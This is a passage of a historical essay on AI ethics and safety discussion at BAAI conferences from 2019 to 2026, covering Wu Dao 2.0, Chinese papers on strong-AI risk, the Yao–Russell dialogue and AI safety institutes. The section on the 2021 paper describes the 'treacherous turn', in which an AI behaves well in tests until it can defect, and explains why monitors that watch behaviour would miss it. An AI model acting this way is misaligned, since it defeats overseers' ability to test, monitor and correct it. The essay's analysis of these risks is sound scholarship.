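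Their second, independent argument is that people can agree on a rule for different reasons, an idea the philosopher John Rawls called "overlapping consensus". Buddhists and Western liberals, for example, may both support human rights although they disagree about the importance of the individual. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had objected that such rules risk becoming so thin that they require nothing. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a rule is stronger when several traditions support it for serious reasons of their own.

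This is convincing for human rights as an idea, but less so for enforcement. Their other example was the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined. They acknowledged that powerful states and companies may have little reason to cooperate, but answered that networks of experts had helped bring about arms control and protect the ozone layer. They also cited Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a US military AI project, after more than 4,000 employees protested. The Pentagon, however, continued the project with other companies.

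The paper's most important point for later BAAI forums was that, without cooperation, competition between countries or companies could lead them to invest too little in safe AI. The "malicious AI race" clause in the Beijing AI Principles concerns a similar danger. The paper also suggested that agreements to avoid threats to safety and security might be an easier place to start, since every culture values both, but it cautioned researchers against neglecting shared hopes for AI.

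The paper listed the BAAI Conference among the most prominent meetings on AI ethics and governance. That was generous for a mostly technical conference, and Zeng worked for BAAI. The paper's practical proposals were modest, and some of them happened. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh edited the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*, which included Chinese and Japanese translations of the paper. They also chaired a yearly workshop that built on the paper and was held for the third time in December 2022, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023).

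## The 2021 and 2022 forums and the arrival of large models

BAAI held its third conference from 1 to 3 June 2021, by which time it was building very large AI models. It had published the Beijing AI Principles in 2019 mainly as rules for other people's systems, but clauses such as Control Risks now applied directly to its own most prominent project.

No title, chair, speaker list or programme is known for an ethics or governance forum in 2021. The conference had 29 forums, on subjects including drug discovery, AI start-ups and women in AI, so one of the others may have covered ethics. The opening talks were on subjects other than ethics and governance. Yoshua Bengio, who later led the International AI Safety Report, discussed "System 2", or slow, logical reasoning.

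The 2022 conference is better documented. It ran from 31 May to 2 June with 26 forums and about 200 experts, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2022 BAAI Conference to Be Convened on May 31* (2022). One forum covered AI ethics and governance, and its organizers, moderator and main speakers are known.

### Wu Dao 2.0

The main news of the 2021 conference was the model Wu Dao 2.0. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Global Times reported that this beat the record of 1.6 trillion set by Google's Switch Transformer. BAAI had released the first version only in March. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and BAAI's vice director of academics, led the project.

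Wu Dao's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability and exaggerates its lead. The model relied on FastMoE, a system for training "mixture of experts" models, which send each input to a few specialized parts of the network and leave most parameters idle at any moment. FastMoE had the practical advantage of running on ordinary hardware, while Google's system needed Google's own chips, according to Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*.

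At the conference, BAAI's researchers showed the model working with language and images. It could write essays and traditional Chinese poems, caption pictures and produce nearly photorealistic art from a description. Tsinghua University called it the world's largest natural-language model and explained that it worked by reproducing statistical patterns in its training data.

Tang told the conference that Wu Dao was meant to make machines think like humans and pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* quotes BAAI's chair, Zhang Hongjiang, as saying that "the way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer". He compared the project to a power plant for the future of AI.

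Tang also gave a keynote on Wu Dao that year at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. His abstract, in the conference's *Keynote Speakers*, again gives AGI as the goal and describes how one of the models outperformed an earlier system on a language test. It doesn't mention risk, which is normal for a technical talk, and other keynotes at the conference dealt with fairness and safety. But if large models were the way to AGI, the Principles' call for research into AGI's risks was already relevant to Wu Dao.

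### The 2021 paper on strong AI

Huang Tiejun, BAAI's head, was writing about those risks at the time. On 1 June 2021, the day the conference opened, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published online a paper he had written with Gao Wen of the Peng Cheng Lab and five other researchers. The paper, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), discusses technical responses to the *anquan* risks of strong AI. The journal's English title for the paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, translates *anquan* as "security", although much of the paper is about losing control of a machine.

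The paper names three sources of risk. The first is opacity. If a machine diagnoses a patient and nobody can tell which symptoms it relied on, doctors can estimate its reliability only from statistics. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware, as when a European rocket failed because a number was too large for its computer. Hackers could also exploit such weaknesses.

The third source, "autonomous consciousness", is the most speculative. Strong AI might design the rules of its own evolution and improve itself repeatedly until people could no longer understand it. The argument draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn". A weak AI is easy to control, but once it surpasses people in every field, nobody can be sure it will keep obeying.

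Liu and colleagues compared the relationship between people and strong AI to that between an employer and an agent who can devise their own strategies. This ability makes testing much less useful, because good behaviour in early tests would not show that the system would be reliable later.

They considered four of Bostrom's methods for giving a powerful system safe motives:

- **Direct specification:** people write the rules or goals themselves. The difficulty is in the wording, since an AI told to keep people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles.
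- **Domesticity:** designers limit the system's ambitions, so that it chooses to stay within set bounds.
- **Augmentation:** designers start with a being that already has good motives and increase its intelligence. Its motives might not survive the change.
- **Indirect normativity:** people give the AI a procedure for working out its own norms.

The paper also proposed explicit rules to block individual harmful actions, and a separate monitor to follow a system's behaviour over time and interrupt it. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the system's behaviour, which the paper had just argued can mislead. If a system behaved well until the treacherous turn, the monitor would have no reason to interrupt it before then.

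The paper's emphasis on consciousness is also a weakness. The AI in the smiling example needs only a badly stated goal and the power to pursue it to do harm, whether or not it is conscious. Although the paper treats autonomous consciousness as a danger, it elsewhere recommends research that might help AGI develop it.

The paper is still strong evidence of early concern. It states that the default result of an "intelligence explosion", a rapid increase in AI's abilities, would be catastrophe. It also criticizes researchers and companies in China for rarely paying attention to AGI safety.

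However, the paper is about machines modelled closely on the brain, not large models. The authors expected AGI to run on such machines, and thought that improving the algorithms of existing "weak AI" could never produce it. They hoped the necessary brain research would be possible within 20 years. BAAI's chair and its head therefore had different routes to AGI in mind that week, and Huang's warnings did not apply to the model BAAI was presenting.

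Ethics remained a subject alongside strong AI. The same issue of the journal included *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021), on the ethical supervision of AI in China. The paper covered machine rights, social trust, the safety of data and algorithms, and legal responsibility, and recommended widening regulation in stages as the technology advanced. Gao Wen co-wrote both papers.

### BAAI's survey of large models

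BAAI's researchers discussed the risks of large models more directly in *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a long survey from March 2022. In its section on reliability and security, they warned that researchers had concentrated on bigger datasets and more computing power while neglecting security, and that if this continued, the danger would grow as people used the models for more serious work.

The section recommends two lines of research. The first would make a model's output more reliable by combining training data with other kinds of knowledge. Tang had described Wu Dao's purpose in similar terms, so this research was a way to improve performance as well as safety. The second would protect models from attack. Researchers could use simulations to find likely disturbances and estimate their probability, and could design models that trace fraudulent data to its source.

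These are mostly security problems in the English sense of the word. The section does not cover models that work as designed but pursue the wrong goal. The survey has a separate chapter on governance.

In *Import AI 290*, Jack Clark (2022), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought the survey was important mainly as a statement of intent. He compared it to a plan from a big private laboratory such as Microsoft or Google. But BAAI had close ties to the government and universities, so he expected any models it built to spread more evenly through China's AI sector, with vast implications for safety. Wider access would let more researchers look for faults in a model, but it would also give more people the chance to misuse it.

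A few days later, Carlini (2022) reported in *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research* that the survey contained text copied from at least a dozen other papers, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what BAAI's own researchers thought.

### The 2022 ethics and governance forum

BAAI hosted the forum on 1 June 2022 with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Center for AI Governance. Liang Zheng, I-AIIG's vice dean, moderated. The best record is I-AIIG's news report, *Advancing AI trustworthiness* (2022).

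Zhao Zhiyun, who headed an AI research centre at the science ministry, counted more than 100 documents on AI ethics and governance worldwide. Zeng had counted 76 in October 2020. Zhao thought that people agreed, despite their different approaches to regulation, that they should get the most out of AI while protecting important human values.

Wendell Wallach, a guest at the 2019 conference and now an academic member of I-AIIG, compared regulation in China, the United States and the European Union. He said China was moving fast and running large-scale experiments that other countries could learn from. It had introduced rules for recommendation algorithms the year before. In 2019 Wallach had mostly discussed voluntary measures to try before legislation, but by 2022 there were laws and legislative proposals to compare. He thought each approach had advantages and none could handle everything.

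Chen Xiaoping of the University of Science and Technology of China said rationality, controllability and social impact were three challenges that each needed its own combination of law, ethics and technology. Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo presented a survey he had conducted with Haruka Maeda on how Japanese people felt about cases of algorithmic bias. He wanted to use the results to train users, designers and programmers to recognize such bias.

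The most practical proposals concerned evaluation. Li Renhan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University called an AI evaluation system "important infrastructure" for governance, because it could help balance innovation with control. Xue Lan, I-AIIG's dean, ended the forum with five suggestions, one of which was a system for evaluation, early warning and control. The others were better governance mechanisms, putting laws and standards into effect, education, and international cooperation.

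Such a system could in principle have covered Wu Dao. But an evaluation is useful only if its designers know which failures to look for, and the news report gives no examples. It also doesn't mention large models or Zeng, though he may have been among the panelists it leaves unnamed.

The speakers at Zeng's yearly workshop with Cambridge that December included Danit Gal and experts from Malaysia, South Africa, Brazil and Russia, according to *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023). The recordings are on the channel of the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng also founded.

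### Did large-model risk replace ethics?

The documents do not show a simple shift from ethics in 2019 to large-model risk by 2022. The table compares how the two technical texts and the reported forum talks addressed four risks.

| Risk | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | *A Roadmap for Big Model*, section on reliability and security, 2022 | Forum talks reported by I-AIIG, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Only as a fault in training image generators | Absent | The subject of Sakura's survey |
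| Misuse | Faked videos, hacking and AI weapons | Attacks on models and fraudulent data | Absent |
| Opacity | One of the three main sources of risk | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | The main concern | Absent | "Controllability", without details |

Anyone who wanted to know whether a large model could escape human control would have had to combine ideas from all three sources.

Chen's use of the word "controllability" is the closest link between the forum and the strong-AI paper. But the word had been common in Chinese AI policy since at least 2019, and could mean something as ordinary as an operator being able to switch off a machine. Without details of his talk, his use of it is not evidence that anyone discussed the treacherous turn at the forum.

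### The Yao–Russell dialogue of June 2023

A year later, on 10 June 2023, the BAAI Conference held a forum devoted to AI safety and alignment, where Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, spoke with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) uses Yao's Chinese name.

Russell contrasted AI with aircraft engineering. An engineer can show how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but nobody could do the same for a large language model, because nobody understood what was happening inside it or even knew all its properties. He feared that technology companies would go on building more powerful systems whatever the risks, and that humans might lose control of their future as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans.

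Russell's argument combined two concerns from the 2021 paper, opacity and loss of control, and applied the concern about opacity to systems already in use. It also did not depend on machines becoming conscious. Russell did not think that ChatGPT or GPT-4 understood the world, and he called large language models just one piece of the AGI puzzle.

Yao was more concerned about the people who own the machines, who might want to change other people's behaviour and hide that intention inside a complicated program. Jeroen van den Hoven had made a similar point about "big nudging" around the time of the 2019 conference. Yao wanted countries to agree on how to govern AI before AGI existed and an arms race began.

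### Chinese scientists or ChatGPT?

The change has two main explanations. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, traces Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. On this account, the concern reached policy in 2021, when a science ministry committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. The other explanation is that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the foreign debate that followed put the subject on the agenda.

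The earlier documents support the Carnegie account of where the concern came from. The Principles named the risks of superintelligence in 2019, Huang publicly doubted people's ability to control AI that November, and the strong-AI paper appeared 18 months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release in 2022 could not have prompted any of them.

But the early concern also drew on foreign ideas. The 2021 paper took its main arguments from Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, and cited OpenAI's safety work as an example for China. These ideas were influential long before ChatGPT, although only a few specialists were discussing them.

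ChatGPT better explains the timing and the new focus on large models. By June 2022, BAAI had presented a record-breaking model and published a survey that warned of security risks, but none of the known talks at its ethics forum covered either. Building large models was apparently not enough to make their dangers a main subject. A year later, Russell discussed ChatGPT and GPT-4 at a BAAI forum on alignment.

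This conclusion depends on an incomplete record. If a 2021 programme were found that listed a talk on large models escaping human control, the case for ChatGPT's influence would be much weaker. It is also hard to separate that influence from the influence of the foreign debate. In May 2023, weeks before the dialogue, Chinese academics and industry leaders signed an international statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

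Singer and colleagues give foreign influence a large role in the later period, arguing that the statement and Britain's AI safety summit that November made AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. Their account is compatible with the other one, because the Chinese scientists already had the concern and events abroad gave them a much larger audience.

### Safety institutes and Li Meng's 2026 warning

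At the BAAI Conference in June 2024, Tegmark's comments led several Chinese panelists to welcome the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute like those in Britain and the United States.

Zeng became founding director of a city-level version, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi*. The institute appears to test Chinese models for safety. Zeng also kept up his earlier interests, lecturing on AI governance and sustainable development in November 2025, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025).

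BAAI was a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. The other founders included Tsinghua, Peking University and Zeng's Institute of Automation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Xue introduced the association and Yao gave the keynote.

The association called itself China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but its main job was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own budget, staff or research teams, although BAAI and some other members tested models themselves. The US government had put BAAI on a trade blacklist, which could make cooperation with American researchers harder.

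Li Meng, who had called strong AI remote in 2019, spoke about it again in Beijing on 23 March 2026, by then a former vice-minister. Zhao, Wu and Xu (2026), in *人工智能治理*, report that he called for firm action to prevent AI from developing abilities beyond human control. He said people should define AI's future and not let AI gain the power to define theirs. He wanted international cooperation and agile governance to achieve this.

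Li had not adopted the strong-AI paper's whole argument. In the same speech he proposed moving from "AGI anxiety" (AGI焦虑) to a future in which humans and machines evolve together, which is close to Zeng's idea of symbiosis. Xue, on the same panel, was more specific about current dangers. He cited a study in which 36.8% of 3,984 add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own, had security problems. He wanted regulators to pay more attention to what such agents do, not only to the content they produce.
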